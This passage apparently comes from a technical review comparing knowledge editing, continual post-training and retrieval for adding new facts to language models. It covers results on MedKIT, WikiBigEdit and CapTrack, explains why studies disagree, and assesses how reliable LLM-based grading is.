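SEEKR kept the most, probably because it trains again on earlier updates. MEMOIR's loss is surprising, since it kept most of its edits through 15,000 zsRE questions. MedKIT's questions may be harder for it to distinguish because they share a long block of instructions and much of their wording. MEMOIR uses the average activations over the whole prompt to select where to store a fact, so similar prompts would lead it to overwrite the same columns.

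AlphaEdit and MEMIT did the most damage to other knowledge, lowering locality scores by an average of 38 and 27 points respectively. Continual post-training barely affected locality in four of the five models but lowered it by 21 to 31 points in the fifth, a medical version of Llama 3 8B.

The researchers also used CapTrack, a set of tests for general abilities. AlphaEdit lowered knowledge and reasoning scores by 79 percent relative to the original model, MEMIT by 36 percent, and WISE by 10 percent. The continual post-training methods lowered them by between 3.5 and 5.3 percent, and retrieval can't cause this kind of damage.

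AlphaEdit's results here are much worse than most of its earlier ones, even though it made only 283 updates. The format may be partly responsible, because it suits AlphaEdit poorly. AlphaEdit links a new answer to a subject, and it was designed around facts such as whom Grete Stern married. In MedKIT, the same treatment can be superior in one disease and inferior in another, and every answer is one of the same three labels.

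Thede and colleagues found the same gap between repeating a fact and using it when they tested four of the methods outside medicine, on WikiBigEdit with two models. Recall rose by 38 to 76 points. Three of the methods also improved on paraphrases, by 20 to 38 points, but GRACE did not. None improved on two-step questions.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about retrieval comes from what researchers put in the store. The table compares the four studies that tested it.

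| Study | What the store held | Material for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | The passage behind each question | Passages and up to ten paraphrases | Retrieval far ahead |
| WikiBigEdit | The edited question and its answer | One question-answer pair per fact | Retrieval far ahead, except on two-step questions |
| Yang and colleagues | Articles on the events in the questions | Articles, or questions about the same events | Supervised fine-tuning ahead of retrieval |
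| MedKIT | Abstracts of many similar studies | The new comparisons, in weekly batches | Training ahead on short answers, no gain on open ones |

A simple search rarely misses an edit when the store contains the edit itself, as it did in the earlier tests of SCR. The search fails more often among thousands of similar documents, and the model must also work out the answer from the retrieved text.

MedKIT shows how much recall is lost in this second step. Even a perfect search would have raised recall by only about 28 points, less than half of SEEKR's 64-point gain, because the prompt would contain an abstract and not the label "inferior". Putting the correct result in the prompt instead raised recall by 60 points. Training looks better than retrieval on this probe partly because it gets the answer in a more convenient form.

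The ranking also depends on the type of question. For questions that asked for recommendations, supplying the correct abstract added 40 points, while no form of training improved the score. A company that wants short factual answers and one that wants advice based on new evidence could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

Results for training vary just as much with the amount and variety of text. SPA came within one question of open-book accuracy on SQuAD, but it used about 600,000 generated tokens per passage. None of the comparisons here used nearly that much text. A few question-answer pairs teach a model to answer those questions, and ten paraphrases of a passage help only a little more. Training's weak results on MedKIT's open questions therefore don't show what hundreds of varied texts about each study would achieve. SPA's tests also didn't involve new facts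 arriving every week, or advice that depends on them.

Studies also define "multi-step" differently. Yang and colleagues used questions whose facts came from one passage, while WikiBigEdit's questions combine two separate updates and leave out the link between them. Retrieval more than doubled accuracy on Yang and colleagues' questions and added about five points for Llama 3 8B on WikiBigEdit's. Results on the BLANK and COUNTER benchmarks differed for a similar reason, since their questions could require facts from several pages.

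All the open models in these comparisons had eight billion parameters or fewer, and the commercial ones date from 2024. Larger and newer models search better, and they combine facts better when they can write out their reasoning. In one of MedKIT's checks, Claude Opus 4.1 made better use of the correct evidence than Llama 3.1 8B did. The agent's poor results may therefore be due more to the small models than to repeated search. It is less clear whether a larger model would also make better use of a fact stored in its weights, because nobody has run MedKIT's training experiments at that scale.

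The scores for open answers also depend on the language models that grade them. Two clinicians graded 100 of MedKIT's responses, and the rank correlation between their grades was 0.76 for open comparisons and 0.62 for recommendations. GPT-4o's grades correlated with the clinicians' average about as well (0.83 and 0.64), and were furthest from it where the clinicians disagreed. GPT-4o also checked only whether a recommendation fitted the comparison, not whether the doses were right or the treatment was safe. Differences of one or two points on recommendations are therefore weak evidence that one method is better, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap between models that learned a result and models given the study in the prompt.
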